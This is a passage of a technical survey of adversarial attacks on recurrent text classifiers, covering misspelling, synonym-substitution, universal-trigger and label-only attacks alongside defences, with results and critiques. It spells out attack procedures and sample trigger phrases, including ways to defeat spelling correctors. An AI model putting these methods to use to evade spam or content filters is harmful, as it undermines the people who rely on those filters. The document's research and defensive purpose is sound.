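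The attack also keeps editing after the label changes. In one legitimate email about gas pipelines, it misspelled 14 of the 23 words, starting with "sujbect woulg yuo hvae". Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, objects that so many misspellings may irreversibly change what a text means. Gao and colleagues believe that most readers would understand their altered texts, but they report no test with readers. They later added an edit that replaces a letter with a look-alike character, which is much harder to notice. A Latin "e" and a Cyrillic one look the same on a screen, but a word containing the wrong one is no longer in the dictionary. On their code page, they describe this as the best-performing edit.

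### Results on eight datasets

Gao and colleagues attacked two kinds of classifier: a word-level bidirectional LSTM with 100 hidden units in each direction, and a character-level convolutional neural network (CNN) with nine layers. A CNN slides small filters along the text, and each filter responds to a short stretch of neighbouring characters. Unlike an LSTM, it has no hidden state that it updates from one token to the next.

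The researchers trained both on eight datasets, which included news items, Amazon and Yelp reviews, encyclopedia entries, questions from Yahoo! Answers, and emails from the energy company Enron mixed with spam. The attack could change each text by an edit distance of up to 30. For comparison, they also misspelled randomly chosen words, and words chosen by the size of the gradient, a white-box rule from Samanta and Mehta (2017). The table shows the average loss of accuracy as a share of the original accuracy:

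| How the attack chose what to edit | Word LSTM | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 68% | 32% |
| Combined | 64% | 30% |
| Replace-1 | 63% | 49% |
| Head | 44% | 11% |
| Size of gradient | 16% | 22% |
| At random | 7% | 11% |

On the four-topic news items, attacks using the Tail score lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Of the altered Enron emails that fooled the model, 90% received the wrong label with a probability above 0.9, so rejecting low-probability answers would have caught few of them. In a version of the study for a security workshop, Gao and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 99% to 40% on Enron emails and from 87% to 26% on film reviews.

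Each substituted letter makes one word unknown, so the attack's thirty edits could remove almost three quarters of an average news item, which has 41 words, but only 16% of an average Enron email, which has 190. Random misspellings lowered accuracy on the news items only from 90.5% to 89.3%. This is surprising, because losing three quarters of the words at random would probably lower it more. Gao and colleagues do not comment on this result. If the random version made fewer edits than the attack, the comparison exaggerates how much the ranking helped.

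The printed figures for the gradient result are inconsistent for the LSTM on news items. Accuracy falls from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative loss of 46%, but the printed loss is 10%. If the accuracies are correct, the average in the table should be 21% instead of 16%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance, but their rule used only its size, and the gradient can be large in a direction that has nothing to do with the unknown token. HotFlip's estimate, which compares specific replacements, would have been a stronger test.

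### Whether the order-based scores exploit recurrence

Head and Tail follow the order in which a recurrent network builds its state token by token, while Replace-1 keeps the text around the scored token. If Head and Tail exploit recurrence, they should do better relative to Replace-1 on the LSTM than on the CNN. They did, with Tail 5 percentage points ahead of Replace-1 on the LSTM but 17 points behind it on the CNN, where Head was no better than random choice. Three quarters of Tail's lead on the LSTM came from two of the eight datasets, the news items and the Enron emails.

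However, the two models also differ in their input, which is words for the LSTM and characters for the CNN. For a character-level model, a Head score might compare "The film was no" with "The film was not", and a single letter rarely changes the prediction much. Thirty edits were also a smaller share of the CNN's input, about 5% of the 603 characters that Gao and colleagues count in an average news item, although that count is high for 41 words. They did not test a character-level LSTM or a word-level CNN, either of which would have helped separate the effect of recurrence from the effect of the input unit.

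Recurrence also does not explain why Tail did so much better than Head. Tail was ahead by 24 points on the bidirectional LSTM, which reads in both directions, and by 21 on the CNN, which has no reading direction. The reason may be that English often puts a modifier before the word it modifies, as in "not dull", and Tail tests the modifier together with what follows it. Gao and colleagues did not investigate this. They also do not report where in the texts the highest-ranked words appeared, so it is unclear whether the attack favoured the beginning and end. Maini and colleagues found that some bidirectional LSTMs were most sensitive to words in those positions.

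### Transfer, and the bias of the unknown token

Gao and colleagues altered texts to fool one LSTM and then gave them to others trained for the same task. The models differed in whether they read only forwards or in both directions, and in whether they started from random embeddings or from GloVe, a published set of word embeddings. Accuracy fell from about 90% to between 20% and 50%. An attacker could therefore rank the words on their own LSTM, without querying the target, and send it only the finished text, much as Papernot and colleagues had proposed with their substitute model.

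Misspellings are likely to transfer between word-level models because a misspelling missing from one model's dictionary is almost certainly missing from another's, so the models lose the same words. Models trained for the same task also tend to rely on similar words. These results therefore do not show that the LSTMs shared a weakness specific to recurrence, and Gao and colleagues did not report whether the altered texts also fooled the CNN.

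Later attacks also succeeded against commercial services. *TextBugger* (2018) reports a 100% success rate on film reviews against Amazon's Comprehend service, within 4.61 seconds and with 97% semantic similarity to the original texts. This result does not show whether the service used a recurrent network.

DeepWordBug is based on the assumption that the unknown token is neutral, so that replacing a word with it only removes information. In the Enron data, about 70% of unknown tokens were in spam, perhaps because spammers misspell words on purpose. A model trained on such data can learn to treat any unfamiliar word as a sign of spam. Gao and colleagues found that the attack was better at making legitimate email look like spam than the reverse, which is the opposite of what a spammer wants. The bias may also explain why random misspellings reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 30% on this dataset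 but by no more than 11% on any other. Part of the attack's success on the Enron emails may therefore come from adding a token that the model associates with spam, rather than from removing important words. A spelling corrector, or retraining on misspelled texts, recovered part of the lost accuracy.

### HotFlip and character-level recurrent models

Misspellings can also fool models that read characters. HotFlip attacks a classifier in which convolutional filters turn the letters of each word into a vector. A two-layer LSTM reads these vectors in order, and its last state determines the predicted class. The classifier was trained on the same collection of news items that Gao and colleagues used.

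HotFlip estimates the effect of changing one letter into another, called a flip, in the same way as for words, but with the alphabet in place of the dictionary. Inserting a letter shifts the rest of the word to the right, so the attack treats it as a series of flips, one for each letter that moves. It treats a deletion the same way, with the letters shifting left. One forward and one backward pass through the network give estimates for every possible flip. An attacker who instead tested every flip by querying the network would need almost 14,000 queries to choose the first one in a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols.

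HotFlip uses beam search to combine several edits. After each edit, it keeps the ten most promising versions of the text and tries further edits on each. It rejects any edit that produces a word in the vocabulary, such as changing "not" to "now". In one news item, it changed "mood" to "mooP", and the classifier went from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech".

When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts in a sample. When the wrong answer needed only 50% confidence, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. On the full test set, using flips alone and accepting any wrong answer, it succeeded on 98.16% of the texts. The classifier's accuracy was 91.73% before the attack, which implies an accuracy of about 1.7% under attack.

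A poster for *HotFlip* reports that the attack needed, on average, only one more flip when it estimated each flip's effect from the gradient than when it measured the effect directly, and that estimating was much faster.

HotFlip also tested whether people could still understand the altered texts. Crowd workers sorted 600 news items by topic, half of them altered, and every altered item had fooled the classifier. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered items. This is better evidence of readability than Gao and colleagues offer, although it covers only sorting news by topic, which people can do without understanding every word.

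Character-level models are fragile for a different reason than word-level ones. A word-level model loses the misspelled word, but a character-level model computes a new vector for it, which may be close to the vector of an unrelated word. After HotFlip changed "local" to "loral", the closest words were "moral" and "coral", and after it changed "talk" to "taln", they were "tall" and "tale". The layers before the LSTM produce this vector, so the LSTM's input already resembles the wrong word. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier containing an LSTM is vulnerable, but not that the LSTM itself causes the vulnerability.

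Replacing whole words was much harder. When limited to one or two replacements that were likely to keep the meaning, HotFlip caused a word-level CNN to misclassify only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had originally classified correctly.

### Attacks on translation

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, applied the method to models that translate French, German and Czech talks into English. These models also build word vectors from characters and pass those vectors to recurrent layers. The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference.

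If the attacker only wants to ruin the translation, gradients add little. For French, random misspellings lowered the score from 37.5 to 6.9, and misspellings chosen with the gradient lowered it to 5.4. Gradients helped much more when the attacker wanted to remove one particular word from the translation. This took an average of 1.5 to 1.9 character changes with gradients and 5.3 to 7.7 without them, depending on the language. The black-box attacker in this comparison made random edits instead of ranking words by importance as DeepWordBug does, so the gap may overstate the value of seeing inside the model.

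Some of these attacks had surprisingly local effects for a recurrent network. Changing the name "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" in a German sentence changed "Augustine" to "Rutgers" in the English output and left every other word the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried to replace a word in the translation with a specific word they had picked. In one case, misspelling the German for "psychotherapist" turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in the English. Attacks of this kind succeeded far less often. The success rate when the new word was the model's hundredth most likely word for that position was less than a tenth of the rate for the second most likely.

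## 2018 onwards: synonym substitutions and inserted phrases

A spelling checker would undo many of DeepWordBug's edits, and most people would notice "thuosands" even if they could still read it. From 2018, researchers looked for ways to change a text while keeping its spelling correct, its grammar intact and its meaning the same, usually by replacing words with synonyms. A synonym in the model's dictionary has its own embedding, so the attacker no longer relies on the unknown token to erase a word.

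### A genetic search for synonyms

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked an LSTM that labelled reviews from the film site IMDB as positive or negative. It had 128 units, averaged its outputs over all positions, and was right on 90% of test reviews. The attack needs the model's output scores but not its gradients. It repeats one basic step, which replaces a single word:

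1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings, and discard any beyond a fixed distance.
3. Rank the rest with a language model, which estimates how well each word fits its context, and keep the best four.
4. Try each of the four in the text, and keep the one that most raises the classifier's score for the wrong label.

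Ordinary embeddings also place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, so Alzantot and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to make a word's nearest neighbours its synonyms.

The genetic algorithm starts by applying this step once to each of 60 copies of the text, rather than repeatedly to one copy. If none of the resulting versions fools the classifier, it keeps the best one and makes 59 new ones. To make each new version, it draws two parents, favouring those with higher scores, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and applies the step to the result. If one parent has "horrific" for "terrible" and the other has "youngsters" for "kids", the new version may have both. In a recurrent network, the effect of one replacement can depend on another, and this search scores whole combinations. The attack was limited to 20 rounds and to changing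 20% of the words.

The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews that the LSTM had classified correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. The LSTM's accuracy on unmodified reviews was 90%, which implies an accuracy of about 3% under attack. In one negative review, the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and made three other replacements. The classifier went from 78% confidence in "negative" to 60% in "positive".

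Repeating the basic step on a single text succeeded on only 52% of reviews. This comparison overstates the genetic algorithm's advantage, because the simpler search also picked its words at random instead of starting with the most important ones. The genetic algorithm also requires a lot of computation. With these settings, it can send the classifier about 6,000 queries if it runs for all 20 rounds. *TextAttack* (2020), which describes the toolkit of that name, reports that genetic attacks can take more than four days on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

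### TextFooler

A simpler search turned out to be enough. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which ranks words by deleting each one and measuring the change in the model's scores, much as DeepWordBug does with the unknown token. It skips stop words, then goes through the others in order of importance:

1. Collect up to 50 synonyms whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's. (The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction.)
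2. Remove any synonym with a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining synonym into the text, and reject it if a separate model that turns whole sentences into vectors finds that the meaning has changed too much.
4. If any synonym changes the label, choose the one that best preserves the meaning, and stop. Otherwise, keep the synonym that most lowers the score of the correct label, and go on to the next word.

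Jin and colleagues tested the attack on a bidirectional LSTM with 150 hidden units, using 1,000 texts from each dataset:

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20 | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 96.0% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 629 |
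| News items, by topic | 43 | 91.3% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 273 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 94.0% | 16.4% | 10.1% | 3,343 |

A word-level CNN, which has no recurrence, did about as badly, with accuracies under attack between 0% and 15.9%. The fake-news detectors held up best because the attack could easily make real articles look fake but was much less effective at making fake articles look real, the change a propagandist would want.

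Jin and colleagues compare their 5.1% of words changed on IMDB with the genetic algorithm's 14.7%. However, Alzantot and colleagues had cut their reviews to 100 words, so the gap in the number of words changed is much smaller, about 11 against 15. TextFooler also has up to 50 synonyms to choose from, compared with the genetic algorithm's four. The ranking does matter, at least for BERT, a transformer also attacked in the study. On film-review sentences, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5%, but only to 68.3% when it changed the same share of words in random positions. Jin and colleagues did not repeat this test on the LSTM.

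Synonym attacks transferred poorly between models. Jin and colleagues tested other models on altered IMDB reviews that had fooled the LSTM, and the CNN classified 74.9% of them correctly and BERT 87.9%. DeepWordBug's misspellings had transferred much better, perhaps partly because the models in that test were more alike. A synonym may also mislead only the model the attacker chose it for.

### When a greedy search is close to the best attack

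There are far too many combinations of replacements to check them all, so TextFooler uses a greedy search, which handles one word at a time and never goes back to change an earlier choice. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* when a greedy search is guaranteed to come close to the best attack.

Let S be the set of positions that the attacker may edit, and let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that any allowed replacements at those positions can produce. The function f is submodular if adding a position i to a small set raises f by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

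```
f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A)  ≥  f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)     for A ⊆ B and i not in B
```

In other words, the more words the attacker has already changed, the less another change adds. f never falls as S grows, because the attacker can always leave a word alone. For functions with both properties, a greedy choice of m positions achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest increase that any m positions could give. If the best five replacements raise the score from 0 to 1, the greedy five raise it to at least 0.63, which may not be enough to change the label.

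Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for a recurrent classifier that uses its last state, under these conditions:

- the hidden state is a single number;
- the weight on the previous state is positive, and so is the weight that turns the last state into a score;
- the activation function never decreases and is concave, which means that its slope never increases.

The effect of a small change at one position is the product of the weights and the activation function's slopes at that step and all later steps. Each replacement the attacker makes raises the later states to values where the activation function is flatter, so the product for the other positions can only shrink.

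Real LSTMs do not meet these conditions. The one that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units. Even a basic network with a single-number state can fail them, because tanh is concave only above zero. Take the scalar network with w = 0.9 and two inputs. The table gives its last state when an attacker raises one input or both, starting from two neutral inputs or from two strongly negative ones:

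| Edited inputs | From 0 and 0, adding 1 | From −2 and −2, adding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.99 |
| First only | 0.60 | −0.96 |
| Second only | 0.76 | −0.70 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0 |

Starting from neutral inputs, the first edit adds 0.60 by itself but only 0.17 after the second edit, so the edits have diminishing returns. Starting from negative inputs, the first edit adds only 0.03 by itself but 0.70 after the second, so an attacker who tested it alone would think it had little effect.

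The requirement of positive weights is just as restrictive. If a replacement raises the score in one context, it never lowers it in another, so the network cannot learn that "not" reverses the effect of "dull". The theorem therefore excludes much of the temporal dependence that distinguishes a recurrent network from a word count. Experiments, rather than the theorem, show that greedy attacks work so well on LSTMs.

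Lei and colleagues' attack paraphrases whole sentences before it replaces individual words. When allowed to paraphrase 20% of the sentences and replace 20% of the words, it reduced their LSTM's accuracy from 93.3% to 16.5% on real and fake news and from 96.4% to 30.0% on Yelp reviews. Replacing up to 10% of the words fooled the LSTM on only about 5% of Yelp reviews, but this rose to almost 60% when the attack could first paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences. In a long, enthusiastic review of a dog groomer, the attack changed "some of the big name conglomerates out there" to "some of the big names below", along with a few other words in the same sentence, and the LSTM switched from "positive" to "negative", with 100% confidence each time.

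### One phrase for every text

All of these attacks search for new edits to each text. A universal attack instead relies on one phrase that works on almost any text, so once one person finds it, others can use it without querying the model. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, and Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, developed such attacks in parallel. Both attacks need white-box access to a model during the search.

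Wallace and colleagues put a meaningless phrase such as "the the the" in front of each text in a batch and compute the gradient of the average error for the label they want. For each word of the phrase, they use HotFlip's estimate to find the replacement that should reduce this error most. They repeat this with further batches until the phrase stops improving. Behjati and colleagues instead move each word's embedding along the gradient and take the nearest real word.

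Wallace and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM trained on sentences from film reviews. They added phrases that contained no opinion words to its input. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive sentences reduced the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word phrase reduced it to 46%, and a ten-word phrase to 13%.

Behjati and colleagues compared three LSTMs on news items with four topics, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows accuracy after they inserted words at the beginning of each item:

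| Inserted words | Forward LSTM, last state | Forward LSTM, average | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The single-word attack on the last-state model used "abandonware" (software its owner no longer supports), and the usual wrong answer was "Sci/Tech". Five random words reduced accuracy by only about 5%, so searching for the right words mattered. Averaging or reading in both directions protected well against one word but hardly at all against three.

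They also moved the insertion point in the last-state model:

| Inserted words | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 92.0% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 30.1% | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 51.0% | 45.9% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 29.0% | 27.1% |

Attacks on this model worked much better when words were inserted at the beginning of a news item than at the end, even though the effect of the inserted word had to persist through the whole item. Behjati and colleagues conclude that the model gives more importance to the beginning. One possible reason is that news items usually open with a headline, so the model may have learned to rely on the first few words. Another is that the first word arrives when the memory cell is empty and can influence how the gates treat everything after it. They did not test either explanation. For the bidirectional LSTM, one inserted word did more damage at the end,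 but three did more at the beginning.

Behjati and colleagues report similar results for film-review sentences with five grades of opinion, where one word reduced the last-state model's accuracy from 91.6% to 44.6%. The original 91.6% is surprisingly high, given that Wallace and colleagues' model reached only 86.4% on an easier, two-grade version of the same dataset.

Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of a phrase's position only in question answering, on BiDAF, a model that combines LSTMs with attention. They had optimised their phrases for the beginning of a paragraph, but many still worked at the end, and moving one there raised its success rate from 31.6% to 37.4%. Shuffling the words on either side of the planted answer usually made a phrase much less effective, although the best shuffled versions came close to the original.

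A universal phrase may work because of the training data rather than the model's design. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When they added "nobody" to the start of second sentences that did follow, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 0.03% in a model built on LSTMs and to 0.15% in one based on attention without recurrence. In the training data, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions, and both models had learned to rely on that association.

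### One shift for every token

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, add the same small vector δ to the embedding of every token in every text. They trained δ to raise the model's average error while keeping its length below a limit. In a basic recurrent network, the effect is easy to work out:

```
h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U(x_t + δ) + b) = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + (b + Uδ))
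```

The shift amounts to a permanent change in the bias b, and its effects accumulate. In the scalar network with w = 0.9 and neutral inputs, adding 0.05 to a single input moves the state by at most 0.05 and the effect then fades, but adding 0.05 to every input makes the state climb to about 0.35 and stay there. In an LSTM, the shift would also push each gate in a constant direction, which could change how much of the text the network retains.

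Gao and Oates tested only BERT, so for recurrent networks this is an inference from the equations. On film-review sentences, the trained shift reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 58.5%, while a random shift of the same length had no effect. On average, about 84% of a token's five nearest neighbours stayed the same after the shift. To turn the shift into text, Gao and Oates replaced one token with its nearest neighbour after the shift. In a grammar test, this changed "the bears sniffed" to "a bears sniffed", and BERT's answer changed from acceptable to unacceptable. The new answer was correct because the new sentence is ungrammatical, a problem Gao and Oates acknowledge.

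### The dispute over validity

The success rates mean little if the changes would also alter people's answers. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. The volunteers did not label the unaltered reviews, so some of the mismatches may be ordinary disagreement. The volunteers also rated how similar each altered review was to the original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues describe the difference as small.

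TextFooler did better. For 100 film-review sentences altered to fool the LSTM, human judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time. They rated the grammar of the altered sentences at 4.01 out of 5, against 4.22 for the originals, and the similarity in meaning between the two versions at 0.91 out of 1. If the LSTM was right to change its answer in the remaining 8% of successful attacks, its accuracy under attack would be about 9% instead of 3.1%, so changed labels cannot explain most of the drop in accuracy.

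The stronger objection is that these attacks can damage meaning and grammar even when the correct label stays the same. When Morris and colleagues imposed stricter requirements on both, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Hauser and colleagues, in *BERT is Robust!*, and Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) also argue that many altered texts change the meaning or read unnaturally. Jin and colleagues give examples of their own attack's mistakes, such as changing "One man shows the ransom money" to "One man testify the ransom money". Their published algorithm may make such errors more likely because it compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large one.

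Sentence paraphrases can have the same problem. When Lei and colleagues asked five people to label original and altered texts, the majority labeled 100% of Yelp reviews and 80% of emails correctly, whether original or altered. But for news articles, the majority was right on 70% of the originals and only 50% of the altered versions, no better than guessing whether an article was real. The sample was tiny, and if the 60 texts were divided equally among the three datasets, the drop represents only two articles.

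Inserting "zoning tapping fiennes" into a review does not change the reviewer's opinion, but any reader would notice it, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can easily detect such phrases. It is less clear whether inserting "nobody" preserves the meaning. In front of a sentence about a man walking, it could suggest that nobody is walking, so a model that predicts a contradiction is not clearly wrong.

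One response has been to build attacks that produce more natural text. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports finding universal phrases that fool classifiers and look natural to people. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports a success rate above 90% on every model tested, with at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler, but also reports that some of its replacements are not synonyms.

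The other response is that attackers often don't need perfect prose. A spammer, for example, needs a message that gets through the filter and that the recipient can understand. TextFooler's results are good evidence of what such an attacker could do to an LSTM, but much weaker evidence that an LSTM fails on text that a careful reader would accept as unedited.

### Attacks that see only the label

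TextFooler and the genetic algorithm both need the model's scores. An attacker who sees only labels cannot rank words by deleting them one at a time, because a single deletion rarely changes the label. Lowd and Meek avoided this problem in 2005 by starting from a message that was barely spam, where one word could change the label. Some recent synonym attacks instead start from a text that already has the wrong label. SSPAttack, for example, replaces words with synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the wrong label.

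*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) describes several other attacks that get more information out of each label. LeapAttack estimates which direction to move in by making small changes near the point where the label switches. TextHacker records which edits have changed the label and uses that record to rank the words. VIWHard trains a substitute model to identify important words without querying the target.

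Chen and colleagues point out that these attacks succeed on different texts, so an attacker can gain by running several in sequence. A weak attack may still help if it works where the strong ones fail. Seven attacks can form 210 sequences of three. Their method, OASIS, uses an evolutionary search to find a sequence that succeeds often and changes few words, testing candidates on 100 film-review sentences with BERT as the target. It then uses the chosen sequence on other datasets and models without further adjustment. Each attack starts from the original text with what remains of a shared query budget. An altered text counts as a success only if it also stays within limits on the share of words changed and the loss of similarity.

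Chen and colleagues report that this sequence consistently outperformed the individual attacks and combinations other researchers had built by hand. The targets included a word-level LSTM, a CNN, a smaller version of BERT and the large language model Qwen2.5. Because the search used only BERT, it could not have tailored the sequence to an LSTM's hidden state.

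## Defences that retrain the model or repair the text

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs perturbed to raise its error, was first applied to recurrent networks in 2016, the same year as the first attack on them. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) used it in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* to try to reduce an LSTM's errors on ordinary text, not to stop attackers. Later researchers adapted the method into defences, while others left the model unchanged and tried to repair the text before it reached the model.

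### Training on perturbed embeddings

At each training step, the program finds a small perturbation that makes the model do worse on a training text. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer both with and without the perturbation. Since a word cannot change by a small amount, Miyato and colleagues perturb the embeddings. Let s be the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one long vector, and let y be the correct label:

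```
g     = ∇_s log p(y | s; θ)
r_adv = −ε g / ||g||_2
L_adv = −(1/N) Σ log p(y_n | s_n + r_adv,n; θ)
```

The gradient g points in the direction that raises the probability of the correct answer fastest, so r_adv moves the embeddings a distance ε in the opposite direction. If g is (3, −4) and ε is 0.5, r_adv is (−0.3, 0.4). Training minimises the ordinary error plus L_adv, the average error on the N perturbed texts.

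Random noise of the same length has far less effect. An IMDB review averages 239 words, which at 256 coordinates per word gives about 61,000 coordinates. In a space that large, typically only about 1/250 of a random vector's length lies along g.

The limit ε applies to the whole text, so the words with the largest gradients receive most of the perturbation. The classifier used the LSTM's final output, and the gradient may fade before it reaches early words. If so, training does little to protect them. Miyato and colleagues rescaled each embedding coordinate to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training text, to stop the model from making its embeddings so long that a perturbation of length ε no longer mattered.

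They also tested a variant, virtual adversarial training, which penalises any change in the model's predicted probabilities under perturbation. It needs no correct labels, so the model can also learn from unlabelled texts. The table gives error rates on unaltered test texts for an LSTM that reads only forwards:

| Texts | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% |
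| Reviews of electronic products | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% |
| Reuters news, by topic | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| Wikipedia pages, by category | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% |

On IMDB, random perturbations of labelled reviews lowered the error only to 7.20%. The only result that got worse was on a dataset with fewer than 10,000 labelled sentences and almost eight million unlabelled reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that training favoured stable predictions on the unlabelled reviews over accuracy. Adversarial training also separated opposites, moving "bad" from the third-nearest neighbour of "good" to the nineteenth.

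Miyato and colleagues say they do not intend the method as a defence, because an attacker has to submit real words. The method's perturbations are also smaller than many word substitutions. In their tests, ε = 5 worked well for a whole IMDB review, but after the rescaling two words drawn at random from the training text are typically about √(2 × 256) ≈ 23 apart. Synonyms are closer together, but replacing twelve words, each with a neighbour at a distance of 5, still moves the review by 5√12 ≈ 17. The gradient may also point to a region that contains no words, in which case the model trains on inputs that no attacker can submit.

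Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, applied a version of the method to each word's embedding separately and reported the best result from several radii. On IMDB, their bidirectional LSTM's accuracy under the genetic synonym attack rose from 1.0% to 20.1%. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.5% to 84.6%, so the gain that Miyato and colleagues had found did not appear in this setting.

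### Retraining on altered texts

A developer can also run an attack and train on the texts it produces. Gao and colleagues used DeepWordBug to make 20,000 misspelled training texts, then trained their model on these and the originals for ten more passes. Accuracy on misspelled texts rose from about 12% to 62%, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell slightly. They do not report running the attack again on the retrained model. If they tested it on misspellings chosen to fool the old model, 62% overstates the protection against an attacker who can search for new weaknesses.

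Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) show how large that difference can be in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*. They used PWWS, a greedy synonym attack, against an LSTM that sorted news items by topic. PWWS ranks each word by combining the effect of removing it with the effect of substituting its best synonym. They then retrained the LSTM with altered texts amounting to 10% of the training set. The retrained model correctly classified 86% of the texts that PWWS had altered to fool the original LSTM. But when they ran PWWS on the retrained model, accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 30% for the original. On IMDB reviews, retraining raised accuracy under a fresh PWWS attack only from 2.2% to 3.6%. They suggest that synonym attacks are too slow to supply enough training examples.

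Retraining against misspellings did just as badly in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019), which tested it only on BERT. One well-chosen single-letter edit per sentence cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 90.3% to 45.8%. Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model on new misspellings that fooled its latest version, but accuracy under attack reached only 47.0%. The model learned the misspellings it saw in training but still failed on misspellings of other words. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into pieces, so almost every misspelling gives it a new input. Retraining may have been easier for the word-level LSTM of Gao and colleagues, which only had to learn to classify text without some of the words it relied on most.

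### Correcting the spelling

Instead of changing the model, Gao and colleagues also put a standard spelling corrector in front of an LSTM that sorted news items by topic. It classified 88.45% of unaltered items correctly. They generated the misspellings without the corrector in place:

| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy without corrector | Accuracy with corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.3% | 82.1% |
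| Swap two adjacent letters | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| Delete one letter | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% |

Guessing would give 25%, so deleting two letters per word defeats most of the correction. The corrector has to guess the missing letters. Deletion can also leave a correctly spelled word that the corrector won't change, as when "great" loses its "r" and "a" and becomes "get". An attacker who knew that the service corrected spelling could exploit this by deleting a second letter, without a clever search. Gao and colleagues add that the corrector was slow because it could not process texts in batches.

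### A recurrent network that recognises misspelled words

A better corrector would use the rest of the sentence. In *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (2016), Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do this. They took the idea from people's ability to read words with jumbled inner letters. Pruthi and colleagues extended the network and placed it in front of a classifier.

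The network represents each word by three lists of counts. One records the first letter, one the last letter, and one how often each character occurs in between, regardless of order. With 66 possible characters, each list has 66 entries, so a word becomes a vector of 198 numbers. "Beautiful" and the misspelling "beuatiful" have the same vector, but so do the distinct words "from" and "form". To tell such words apart, a bidirectional LSTM with 50 units processes the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position.

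Its vocabulary has 10,000 words, and for anything else it usually predicts the unknown token. Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways of handling such words:

- pass the word on as the attacker wrote it;
- replace it with a neutral word such as "a";
- ask a second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of film reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

They tested these on film-review sentences, where guessing would be right about half the time. The attacker could swap, delete, insert or substitute letters inside words of at least four letters. The table gives the accuracy of two bidirectional LSTM classifiers, one that reads words and one that builds each word from its characters:

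| Defence | Words: no attack | One edit | Two edits | Characters: no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
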